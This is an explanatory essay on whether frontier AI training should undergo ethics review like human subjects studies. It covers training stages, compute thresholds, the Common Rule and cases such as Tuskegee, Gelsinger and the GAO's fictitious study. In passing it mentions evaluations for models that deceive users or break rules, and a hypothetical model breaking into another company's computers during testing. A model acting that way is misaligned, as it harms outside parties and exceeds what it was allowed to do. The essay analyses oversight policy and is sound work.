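# Should frontier AI training face research ethics review like human subjects studies?

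## Ethics review before research, and what a frontier training run involves

In prospective review, someone other than the researchers examines a planned study before it may begin. This is ordinary practice in research on people. A sociologist at an American university who wants to ask students about their drug use and record their names with their answers may first need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), as research ethics committees are called in the United States. Many surveys need much less review, because eight categories of low-risk research are exempt from most board requirements, according to PolicyRisk, a reference site on regulation. A board with jurisdiction can approve a study, require changes or turn it down under the federal regulation known as the Common Rule.

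A company that trains one of the world's most capable AI models mostly faces no such committee. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, up from less than a million a decade ago. The estimates are rough, but even with a large error, the training run would cost far more than the survey. Current frontier AI laws mainly require developers to publish safety policies and report certain facts, and they leave the decision to start training to the company.

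This contrast alone does not show whether frontier training should face ethics review, because cost is a poor measure of danger. A careless survey can harm the people who answer it in ways that a computation in a data centre may not. The answer depends on whether there is a good reason to treat the two differently.

### Review, approval, audit and liability

A new drug faces several kinds of check. Before any patient takes it, an ethics committee reads the plan for the trial and decides whether the trial may go ahead, which is called prospective review. Inspectors may then audit the trial by visiting the hospitals and comparing their records with the plan. Years after the ethics review, a regulator studies the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug, which is called product approval. If the drug injures a patient, the patient can sue, and liability law determines who pays.

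These checks rely on different evidence. The ethics committee has a plan, some earlier studies and its own judgment, so its approval does not mean the drug is safe or effective. The regulator has trial data. An auditor needs a standard to compare conduct against, and a court needs an injury and someone to hold responsible for it.

The timing of review matters for AI because a model can have effects before anyone sells it. Product approval at release would come after the company's own staff had used the model, perhaps for months. Liability discourages carelessness only to the extent that a company expects to pay, and some harms are too large for any company to pay for or too hard to trace to one model. Prospective review can stop a project before it does harm, but the reviewer has to judge the project when there is the least evidence about it, and review delays harmless projects as well as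 dangerous ones.

### A training run from the first tests to release

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its task well. A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time. Companies differ in the details and keep many of them secret, but they carry out the work in a broadly similar order.

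A frontier training run starts with small test runs. Engineers train models a hundred or a thousand times smaller than the one they want, and compare designs and settings. They score each model by its loss, the average of −log p over a large text, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Lower loss is better. As the amount of computation C grows, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, roughly L(C) = E + A·C^(−b), where E is the part that no amount of training removes. Engineers find A and b by fitting the curve to the small runs. If b were 0.05, ten times the computation would shrink the removable part by about 11%. They then extend the curve to predict the loss of a model that nobody has built yet. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*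 (2026) that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. They cannot tell from the curve which particular skills will appear. At this stage the developer decides how large the model will be and how long to train it, and can still change nearly all of this plan at little cost.

At the same time, staff assemble the training data. They gather web pages, books, computer code and licensed material, remove duplicates, and decide what to filter out, such as personal details or laboratory methods for dangerous viruses. They also decide the proportions, such as how much code to include relative to prose. A document is easy to remove before training begins, but afterwards its influence is spread through the weights, and the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without that document. Researchers have methods for making a model "unlearn" material, but these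 are approximate, and the material sometimes comes back.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes it as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. The model predicts the next token, and the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this for weeks or months on thousands of chips. The main decision is whether to start. After that, engineers watch the loss and repair faults. They can stop the run at any moment, but they cannot recover the chip time already used. Wasting that computation would be serious, though perhaps less so than it sounds. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure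 came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a figure that covers the whole company, including service to its customers. For a firm of that size, a long delay might hurt more than the wasted computation.

During pretraining, the software regularly saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model's weights. Developers mostly use them to restart the run after a hardware failure, but can also use them to test an unfinished model, go back to an earlier version, or pause without losing work. Deleting a checkpoint destroys that version of the model unless someone has copied it. Checkpoints also make it unclear where a training run begins and ends, because a developer can resume training from an old one months later. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses from published charts that both OpenAI and Anthropic do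 this. If that guess is right, a rule that applies when a run begins needs to define what counts as the beginning.

Post-training turns the predictor into something people can use. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model tries tasks and the software strengthens the behavior that scores well. According to Kaplan, this teaches the model, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant. The developer also decides at this stage what the model should refuse and how it should use tools such as a web browser. Much of this is reversible, since the developer can start again from the pretrained checkpoint. But anyone else who obtains the weights can also remove the refusals with further training.

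Developers then evaluate the model, although in practice they test at several points along the way. Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a weapon. Other tests check whether it deceives its users or breaks rules. The developer uses the results to decide which safeguards to add, whether to train the model further and who may have access to it. The developer can still shelve the model at this stage. But a test can miss an ability if the testers did not think to look for it or did not give the model the right tools.

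Companies often begin using a model internally before the public hears of it. Staff use it to write software, analyse experiments and help build its successor. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic has begun to measure how much of its AI research is done by AI, because of the risk that humans stop understanding how dangerous the resulting systems are. The company decides which staff get access and how much the model may do without a person's agreement. It can withdraw that access in minutes, but it is harder to withdraw the code the model has already written or the research ideas staff have taken from it.

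The last step is release. If customers use the model through the company's own servers, the company can add restrictions later or switch the model off, though it cannot take back answers already given. If the company instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them.

Some of a developer's steps are harder to reverse than others, especially training the model on a set of data and releasing the weights. A review held only at the start of pretraining could still influence the choice of data, but reviewers would have to rely on forecasts because there would be no finished model to test. If the review took place only at release, reviewers could test the model but could not affect anything that had already happened inside the company.

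### Training operations and compute thresholds

A rule that covers only frontier training runs needs a way to distinguish them from smaller projects. The most common way is a compute threshold, a number of training operations (single additions or multiplications) above which the rule applies. The number cited most often is 10^26.

Engineers estimate that pretraining takes about six operations per active weight per token of data. For a hypothetical model with 400 billion weights, all active, and 40 trillion tokens of text, that comes to 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold. A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to reach 10^26, while 25,000 such chips would need about 116 days.

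A developer can do this calculation before the run starts, which suits prospective review, and an outsider may be able to check it against chips and electricity. Wheatley quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

The weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures the computation used in training, which is a poor guide to what the resulting model can do. In December 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN relays a clarification that this total includes post-training. The largest models may have exceeded 10^26, but some of those below it advanced the frontier, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026),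 a Chinese news report. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms and argues that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

Pachocki has proposed a different measure, "common limits" based partly on perplexity, which is loss on another scale. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity comes closer to measuring ability, but Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes a naive comparison misleading. A limit on pretraining loss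 alone would also miss skills that a model gains later through reinforcement learning. And Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as loss falls, but writes in the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Reviewers could use either kind of threshold to decide which runs to examine, but not as a substitute for examining them.

### Whom review might protect

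People who take part in the work, or whose data the developer uses, are the closest equivalent to human subjects in ordinary research. Contractors grade a model's answers and sometimes read disturbing material for hours. Volunteers join trials that test what a model can help them do. Far more people wrote something online or talked to a chatbot, and their words became training data. All these groups have interests in consent, privacy and fair treatment. But federal rules define a human subject partly by interaction with a researcher or identifiable private information, and a public web page often involves neither.

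A training run can affect members of the public who never come near it. Some effects come from the computation itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training one model, Grok 4, emitted 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent. The larger worry is what people could later do with a model, or what a model could do without adequate control. Human subjects boards have little experience with such harms. The Department of Health and Human Services' *IRB review of research* (2020) instructs them to leave out the "long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when they weigh risks.

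Whether the model itself needs protection depends on whether AI systems can be harmed, and people who have thought hard about that question disagree. If some can be, training and testing might harm them, and a reviewer would have to ask how. A model cannot consent in advance, the usual safeguard for human subjects, because it does not exist until the training run has produced it.

A measure that protects one of these groups can harm another or leave it unprotected. Harsher testing may protect the public but expose testers to more disturbing text. Filtering out personal data protects the people it describes but does not reduce a model's ability to break into computers.

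### Five questions about any system of review

Every system of prospective review, whether for surveys, viruses or AI, has to answer the same five questions.

1. What triggers review? It might be the presence of a human subject, government money, a listed pathogen or a number of training operations. Whatever falls outside the trigger goes ahead unseen.
2. Whose interests count? A committee with a duty only to participants may have no authority to refuse a study for the sake of everyone else.
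3. What document does the reviewer examine? A detailed plan, a table of test results and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting) support different judgments.
4. Who reviews? Colleagues at the same institution know the work but may share its interests. Outsiders are more independent and may need access to secrets.
5. What can the reviewer stop? Some reviewers only advise. Others can refuse permission to start, or halt work already under way, and for a training run it matters a good deal whether that power reaches past pretraining to internal deployment.

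## The Tuskegee study and the review boards that followed

In 1932 the United States Public Health Service began studying what syphilis does to people who go untreated. With help from the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Macon County, Alabama, it enrolled 600 Black men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without, and continued the study for 40 years. *U.S. Public Health Service Syphilis Study* (2022) gives these figures and was published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which later ran the study. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They said they were treating the men for "bad blood", a local name for several illnesses, and gave them medical examinations and meals for taking part.

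The physicians had begun by offering treatment. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, so many people came forward that the cost threatened the project, and three of the Service's doctors decided to study untreated syphilis instead. They modeled their work on a study of white men in Oslo, but the Oslo researchers had reviewed the histories of patients from a time when mercury was the only treatment, while the doctors in Alabama watched the disease advance in men they could have treated.

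The 399 men already had late latent syphilis, a long-standing infection without obvious symptoms, as the CDC explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The doctors did not infect anyone. By the late 1940s penicillin was the standard cure, but the Service did not offer it to the men. During the war it had asked the local draft board to exclude men in the study from the army's treatment programme. Some of the men got penicillin from other doctors, but usually too little. Historians estimate that at least 28 men, and perhaps more than 100, died directly of syphilis. The number is uncertain partly because syphilis can kill through heart disease, which has many other causes.

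None of this was secret within medicine. The Service's doctors published their results in journals from 1936 onwards.

### Two chances to stop the study

In February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, required institutions seeking Public Health Service grants to have a committee of the investigator's colleagues review research on people in advance. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, how consent would be obtained, and the risks and benefits. The policy was partly a response to a scandal at a Brooklyn hospital, where doctors had injected cancer cells into patients without telling them what the injections contained. But the policy applied to grantees, so the Tuskegee study, which the Service ran itself, continued without such a committee.

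Later that year Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease cases for the Service in San Francisco, wrote to his superiors to object to the study, and he wrote again in 1968. In February 1969 the CDC brought together a panel of experts, mostly physicians, to decide whether to continue. One member, Gene Stollerman, argued for treating the men. The others disagreed. They worried that penicillin could set off a dangerous reaction in elderly patients, and they thought nobody would have the chance to collect such data again. They suggested getting the support of the county's doctors but did not propose asking the men.

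In 1969, it was reasonable to ask whether penicillin would do an old man more harm than good, and the panel had the medical expertise to discuss it. The men could also have considered the question if someone had told them what disease they had. The panel's expertise did not help with the question of consent, and no one on the panel spoke for the subjects.

Buxtun eventually went to the press. Jean Heller of the Associated Press broke the story in July 1972. The government ended the study that November, when 74 of the men with syphilis were still alive.

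### The Belmont Report and the Common Rule

Congress passed the National Research Act in July 1974. The Act required institutions applying for Public Health Service funds for research on people to have a review board, and it set up a national commission to work out the ethical principles that should govern such research. The commission set out its principles in the Belmont Report, published in 1979. According to a 2011 notice from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), HHS took three principles for all research on human subjects from the report: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

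The commission attached a practical requirement to each principle. Respect for persons requires informed consent, which means that subjects must understand what they are agreeing to and decide for themselves whether to take part. The men in Macon County could not consent to a study of untreated syphilis while they believed they were receiving treatment. Beneficence requires an assessment of risks and benefits. A reviewer who applied it in 1950 would have had to ask what knowledge could justify keeping penicillin from a sick man. Justice requires the fair selection of subjects. The study placed its whole burden on poor Black men in rural Alabama, although syphilis affected many other people too.

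HHS revised its regulations to fit these principles, and on June 18, 1991, other federal departments and agencies adopted the core of those regulations as the Common Rule. The number that joined HHS was 14 according to its 2011 notice and 15 according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). The text of the rule is in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), Code of Federal Regulations, title 45, part 46, subpart A.

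The current version is known as the 2018 revision, although HHS published it in January 2017 and most institutions did not have to comply until January 21, 2019. HHS's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) says the revision aims to protect subjects better and to reduce "burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators". It widened the exemptions for low-risk work and ended yearly review for many studies. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* says the department is considering going further, with more exemptions for low-risk research and an easier path for trivial changes to a study. Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026) criticised the plan as a weakening of protections on September 20, 2026, when the proposed text had not yet appeared.

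### How a board handles one study

Suppose university researchers have a federal grant to find out whether a chatbot helps beginners with laboratory work. They want to pay 100 adults to grow a harmless bacterium over several weeks. Half may ask the chatbot for help, and the other half may use only a search engine. The researchers will film everyone at the bench.

They send the board a protocol, a detailed plan of how they will recruit people, what the volunteers will do, how much the volunteers will earn, who can see the films and when the team will delete them. They also send the consent form, which under the Common Rule must open with a short account of the main reasons a person might or might not want to take part. The form must also describe the foreseeable risks and make clear that anyone can leave at any time without penalty.

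A member of the board's staff usually then decides how much review the study needs. Many anonymous surveys are exempt, as are "benign behavioral interventions" with consenting adults, such as having people solve puzzles under different noise conditions. For a few exempt categories, a board still does a limited review, mainly of privacy. The chatbot study probably would not be exempt, because a benign intervention has to be brief and this study involves several weeks in a laboratory.

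The next level is expedited review, in which the chair or one experienced member decides alone. It is open to studies on a list that HHS maintains if they involve only minimal risk, meaning no more than a person ordinarily meets in daily life or in a routine examination. The chatbot study might fit here. The reviewer can approve it or ask for changes, but only the full board can turn it down. If the researchers had chosen a bacterium that makes people ill, the study would have gone to the full board from the start.

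A board has at least five members. At least one must be a scientist, at least one a nonscientist, and at least one must have no personal or close family tie to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest may answer questions but cannot otherwise take part in the review. The board can call in outside specialists, such as a chatbot expert, but they cannot vote. A majority of members, including a nonscientist, must attend, and a majority of those present must approve the research. The 1969 panel on the Tuskegee study would have had trouble meeting these requirements.

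To approve a study, the board has to find that it meets every criterion in section 46.111 that applies:

- The researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, through sound design and, where possible, by using procedures the subjects would undergo anyway.
- Those risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.
- The selection of subjects is fair.
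- The researchers will seek informed consent from each subject or a legal representative, as far as the rule requires it.
- They will document that consent, unless the board waives the documentation.
- Where appropriate, they will monitor the data to keep subjects safe.
- Where appropriate, they will protect subjects' privacy and keep the data confidential.

The study also needs extra safeguards for any subjects who are vulnerable to pressure, such as prisoners or people with very little money.

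For the chatbot study, a board might ask whether the payment is high enough to make someone ignore a risk, or why the team needs to film faces. The board gives its decision in writing, and if it refuses, it has to explain why and let the researchers respond. University officials can block a study the board has approved, but they cannot allow one it has refused.

The board's authority continues after the study starts. Researchers need its approval before they change the plan, except to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. After a full review, the board reviews the study again at least once a year until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains. The board can also send someone to observe the research. It can suspend or end its approval if the researchers break its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm, and it must report that decision to the institution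 and the federal agency involved.

### A training run under the definitions

A training run has to count as research before the rest of the rule can apply to it. The Code of Federal Regulations defines research as a systematic investigation, including development, testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Training is certainly systematic. A developer could plausibly argue that the purpose of the large final run is to make a product, and that whatever engineers learn from it is a by-product. That argument is weaker for the small test runs beforehand, which look very much like an attempt to gain generalizable knowledge about larger models, even if the company never publishes the results. Calling the whole programme product development would not settle the matter, because an activity that meets the definition counts as research whatever the wider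 programme is called.

The definition of a human subject is a much bigger obstacle. It covers a living person "about whom" an investigator gathers information by interacting with them or intervening in their life, and then uses that information. It also covers a living person about whom an investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information. Software that collects a web page does not interact with its author, and the page is usually not private. Information is private if it is about behaviour that the person could reasonably expect nobody to observe, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay out of public view.

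Some training data looks private by this test. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and many would not expect their words to become public. If a developer keeps those conversations linked to account names, the users might count as human subjects. The word "generate" might also cover a model that reproduces a private address from its training data or works out who wrote an anonymous post. The rule requires federal agencies to reconsider at least every four years what "identifiable" means and which technologies can produce such information, so its scope could change without a new definition of a human subject.

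But much of the research that the definition covers is exempt. Research that reuses identifiable private information is exempt if the information is publicly available. On a literal reading, that might include a medical record stolen and posted online. Reuse is also exempt if the investigator records the information in a way that hides who the subjects are, does not contact them and will not try to re-identify them. A developer that removed names and other identifying details from its users' conversations could probably rely on this second exemption.

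The last obstacle is that the rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and only if that agency has adopted it. A company that trains a model with its own funds is not covered, and neither are its experiments on people, unless another law applies. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them, and Maryland extends the federal protections to privately funded research in the state. HHS (2011) raised the idea of extending the federal regulations to more research, but the final rule did not do so, and it narrowed coverage in one respect. Before the revision, a university could formally promise the government that it would apply the rule to all its studies, whatever their funding. These promises now cover only research that the government conducts or supports, according to a summary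 from the hospital system Geisinger.

A federal grant would meet the rule's funding condition, but if a national laboratory trained a frontier model on public text, the run would still fall outside ordinary board review because it would have no human subjects. The head of the agency can extend the rule to supported research that it would not otherwise cover. Even then, the board could apply almost none of the criteria in section 46.111, because they concern the treatment of subjects.

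The rule does cover other parts of AI work if they receive federal money or something else makes the rule legally binding. The table gives a plain reading of the text for common activities, though a board could disagree about the borderline ones.

| Activity | Are there human subjects? | Likely review if a federal agency pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on public web pages | Usually not | None |
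| Training on users' private conversations | Possibly, if the developer can tell who the users are | Exempt if the developer removes identities and does not try to restore them; otherwise a board may have to review it |
| Contractors grading a model's answers | Not if researchers study only the answers; yes if they also study the graders | Often exempt or expedited |
| Volunteers trying tasks with a model's help | Yes | Exempt, expedited or full, depending on the risk |
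| Automated capability evaluations | No | None |
| Staff using a new model at work | Not unless someone studies the staff | Usually none |

Paid test participants are the clearest example of human subjects. In the chatbot study, the researchers interact with the volunteers and measure how well they do, so the volunteers are human subjects even though the purpose is to learn about the chatbot. Whether contractors who grade answers are also human subjects depends on what the researchers want to know. If the researchers record only which of two answers is better, they are gathering information about the model, but if they examine whether violent text disturbs the graders, or whether older graders prefer different answers, they are gathering information about people.

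Persuasion experiments can need closer review than their low physical risk suggests. Researchers who let volunteers mistake a model for a human debate opponent cannot use the exemption for benign interventions unless the volunteers agreed in advance to be misled.

A project can also come under the rule partway through. Section 46.119 covers research that starts with no plan to involve human subjects and later adds them, and it requires a board to approve the part with people before that part begins. So a federally funded team could train a model without board review but then need approval to test it on volunteers. The board could stop the volunteer study, but it would have no authority over the training, which would already be finished.

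### Long-range effects

Even when a study does have a human subject, the review board has to leave out most of what worries people about frontier AI. Under section 46.111(a)(2), the board must disregard the long-range effects of applying the study's findings, such as "the possible effects of the research on public policy". This instruction predates the 2018 revision, and the Justice Department's copy of the rule in the online eCFR has nearly the same wording.

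There is a good case for this clause. A survey of people on welfare might find that a benefit discourages work, and a legislature could use the finding to cut the benefit, leaving many people worse off. If boards could refuse the survey for that reason, they would be deciding which facts the public may learn, probably according to their members' politics. It is also hard to predict how a discovery will be used, and the five or ten board members who know how to review a consent form have no special ability to do so.

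The clause is lopsided, though, because it limits which risks a board can consider but not which benefits. A board weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits, including the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce. It may therefore give a study credit for the good that the knowledge could do later, while leaving out the harm. This hardly matters for a survey, but it matters more when the knowledge could help someone make a weapon.

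How far the clause applies to AI is debatable. It plainly covers harm from someone using a published training method to build a dangerous model, because that person is applying knowledge gained in research. If a model breaks into another company's computers while its developer is still testing it, the harm comes from the experiment itself rather than from long-range effects of applying knowledge, so a board could fairly say that the clause does not exclude it. But the criteria cover only risks to subjects, and the owners of those computers are not subjects. Researchers must promptly report unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others", which includes outsiders, but this requirement applies after a problem has arisen.

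Deleting the clause would therefore not be enough to bring a training run under review. The approval criteria would also need to cover risks to people outside the study, and the boards would need members who could judge those risks.

In the chatbot study, the board may count as a benefit what the public will learn about whether chatbots help beginners in a laboratory. It is not supposed to count as a risk the chance that a reader will use the results to pick the most helpful chatbot and try to grow something more dangerous. The university's officials could refuse the study because of that risk, since they can block research that the board has approved. Their refusal would stop the experiment, but the company that made the chatbot could still train its successor.

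## How review boards perform in practice

The clinical trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died had more prospective review than most medical research of its time. Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs largely controlled it. In September 1999 he volunteered for the trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which used a disabled cold virus to carry a working copy of the defective gene into the liver. The trial tested only the treatment's safety, and the researchers did not expect it to help participants. Gelsinger died four days after the infusion from a violent immune reaction to the virus.

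Review boards at the university's medical center and at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia had approved the trial, as Steinbrook recounts in *The Gelsinger Case*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal committee on recombinant DNA had also approved it, the committee by 12 votes to 1 with four abstentions. Some committee members had objected to enrolling people who were only mildly ill. The researchers had first planned to treat dying newborns, but a bioethicist at the university had favoured adults because they could consent for themselves. Steinbrook thinks either choice was defensible.

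### What the Pennsylvania boards were told

The protocol required the researchers to halt the study if any participant had a serious (Grade III) reaction. In June 1998 one participant's liver enzymes rose to almost eight times the normal limit, a Grade III sign of liver damage. The trial's sponsor, James Wilson, nevertheless told the university's board that August that there had been "no significant treatment-related or procedure-related toxicities", according to an FDA notice to him (2002). In August 1999, five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, Wilson wrote to the board that "all participants have remained well" and left out further Grade III reactions.

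The researchers had also raised the maximum ammonia level for people joining, from 50 micromoles in the first protocol to 70 in a later version. Wilson sent the board a list of changes that he described as complete. It had dozens of entries but omitted the new ammonia limit, which appeared only on page 19 of the protocol.

The FDA knew more than the boards did. In its *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000), the agency acknowledged that Wilson had discussed some of the Grade III reactions with its officials, and that they had let him enrol another participant after each report. The boards did not hear that the FDA had required an extra participant in one dose group because of such a reaction.

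The consent form changed too. A 1995 version disclosed that monkeys given high doses of a similar virus had died, but the form Gelsinger received did not mention those deaths, according to the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson's *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (2010). FDA officials said nobody had told them about the change, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gene-Therapy Researchers Probe Patient’s Death*. They also accused the institute that ran the trial of reporting two monkey deaths late. Institute officials replied that those monkeys belonged to unrelated studies, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA rips into Penn gene study* (2000).

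Robin Fretwell Wilson concludes that the board "seems to have done everything right" except that it trusted the researchers to follow its instructions, and recommends mandatory monitoring after approval. That may be generous, since the board could have asked for the laboratory results behind the annual reports. But the university was running more than 3,900 studies on people in 2000, and the office that staffed its boards had only five full-time employees in 1998. Outside reviewers of a training run would depend on the developer in much the same way if it ran all the tests and wrote the summaries.

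James Wilson and the university both stood to profit from the research. Wilson had helped found Genovo, which had rights to market his discoveries and supplied more than $4 million a year to the institute he directed. Wilson and his family held 30% of its shares and the university held 3.2%. A separate university committee examined these interests in 1995 and let Wilson keep his shares if they carried no vote. The draft minutes of one meeting included a question about how to avoid liability if a patient died, but the final minutes did not. The consent form disclosed the financial interests in a single sentence, without amounts. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, Wilson's share of the deal was worth about $13.5 million on paper, though he maintains he made far less.

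Wilson denied that money influenced any clinical decision and contested many of the FDA's charges. The university called the death "simply not foreseeable", and in 2005 it and the researchers settled with the government without admitting fault. Gelsinger's father Paul wrote in *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent* that the data "was screaming at them to stop". Accurate reports might not have saved his son, since the earlier participants recovered and monkeys given a similar dose had only minor liver damage. But the protocol called for a halt after a Grade III reaction, and the boards could not insist on that without knowing such a reaction had occurred.

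### The Michigan checklist

Many intensive care patients have a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein, and bacteria that enter along it can kill them. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006) describes the results of an effort by Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues to prevent these infections in Michigan. They asked staff to wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible and remove lines that were no longer needed. A checklist helped staff follow these steps.

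The researchers compared infection rates before and after the change, using data from 103 intensive care units. The mean rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 within 18 months, and the median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. But the study had no control group. When English hospitals copied the programme, *"Matching Michigan"* (Bion et al., 2013) reported that infections were also falling in units that had not yet started it. The Michigan checklist probably helped, but some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

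The Johns Hopkins review board had treated the checklist project as exempt. After a complaint, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for HHS, found in 2007 that the researchers had introduced a change to study its effect on patients. The project had therefore needed proper board review, and patients' consent unless a board waived it. Data collection stopped, and the surgeon Atul Gawande attacked the decision in the *New York Times*. In February 2008 OHRP announced that the hospitals could keep using the checklist as ordinary care. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent.

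OHRP had a reasonable case on the wording of the rule. But a hospital could have imposed the same checklist without asking any board, as long as it was not trying to learn whether the checklist worked. The rule therefore put an extra burden on hospitals that measured their results, although measuring added almost no risk. The board had let the study go ahead, and the regulator objected after the results were out, so it is not quite right to say, as critics sometimes do, that a board blocked a lifesaving measure.

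### The fictitious surgical study

In 2008 and 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested whether a board would approve a fictitious study. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), GAO's testimony to Congress, describes how its staff invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence and Adhesiabloc, a product to help women heal after surgery. They based Adhesiabloc on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn because it harmed patients, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*. They sent the study plan to three commercial boards.

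One of the boards, Coast IRB, unanimously approved the plan and described the product in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the product, but nobody there checked the FDA's public database, which had no record of it. Coast asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand, but didn't ask to see the animal studies that the plan mentioned.

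The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one of them called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

GAO had picked boards that required little initial paperwork, so one approval out of three is weak evidence of how often boards in general would fail. Coast's approval does prove that a dangerous study could get through, and the other two boards' objections would not have cancelled it. Coast later closed.

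The investigators also created a fake review board, registered it with HHS and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan for a trial involving invasive surgery. HHS officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information in registrations was true and would not consider checking worthwhile even with more staff.

### Variation, delay and cost

Boards often disagree about the same study. Green, Lowery and colleagues submitted one low-risk study to 43 Veterans Affairs sites and described the results in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). One site exempted the study, ten gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board and one refused it as too risky. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants. Approval took a median of 286 days, and the researchers' staff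 spent 4,680 hours on it, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

Local conditions can justify some differences between boards, but they hardly explain why one board would exempt a study that another considers too dangerous to permit. Since 2020 the Common Rule has required most federally supported studies involving several institutions to use a single board. This removes much of the repeated work, but an error by that board can affect every site, and researchers no longer see when boards would have disagreed.

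A typical review is much faster than the Veterans Affairs example. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) cites a survey in which full-board approval averaged about 25 days at government boards and 44 at university boards. Sugarman and colleagues estimated in *The Cost of Institutional Review Boards in Academic Medical Centers* (2005) that the median center spent roughly $740,000 a year on its boards.

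### Commercial boards and federal inspections

GAO calls commercial boards independent because they do not belong to the institutions doing the research. These boards reviewed 25% of the drug research in FDA data in 2012 and 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by slowing work at universities. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the research that went to commercial boards in 2021.

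A company seeking approval for a trial pays the board that decides on it, and can take its next trial to another board. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that the pursuit of profit or speed could distract these boards from possible harm to participants. Some boards try to separate the business from the decisions by barring members from owning shares in the company and keeping sales staff out of meetings.

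University boards also have conflicts of interest, because their universities depend on research funding. GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic board members in which a quarter of those with a conflict had voted on a study it affected.

Commercial boards are faster. In GAO's small sample, two of them took about three weeks to reach final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. Commercial boards pay their members and may meet several times a week, so their speed doesn't necessarily mean they are careless. No one has compared how well the two kinds of board protect people, so the effect of the commercial boards' conflict of interest is unknown.

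Federal inspections are too few to show how well review boards perform. From 2010 to 2021 the Office for Human Research Protections completed 88 inspections, about seven a year, while overseeing well over a thousand organisations with boards. It finished its first routine inspection of a commercial board in 2022 and found violations. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year, and 4% ended in its most serious finding (7% for commercial boards). But the problems it raised most often in letters to boards were poor minutes and missing written procedures, so a clean inspection mainly shows that a board kept its records in order.

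The FDA has since found that commercial boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each commercial board at least once every five years. OHRP is also working on a better way to choose boards for inspection, but told GAO in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing the work.

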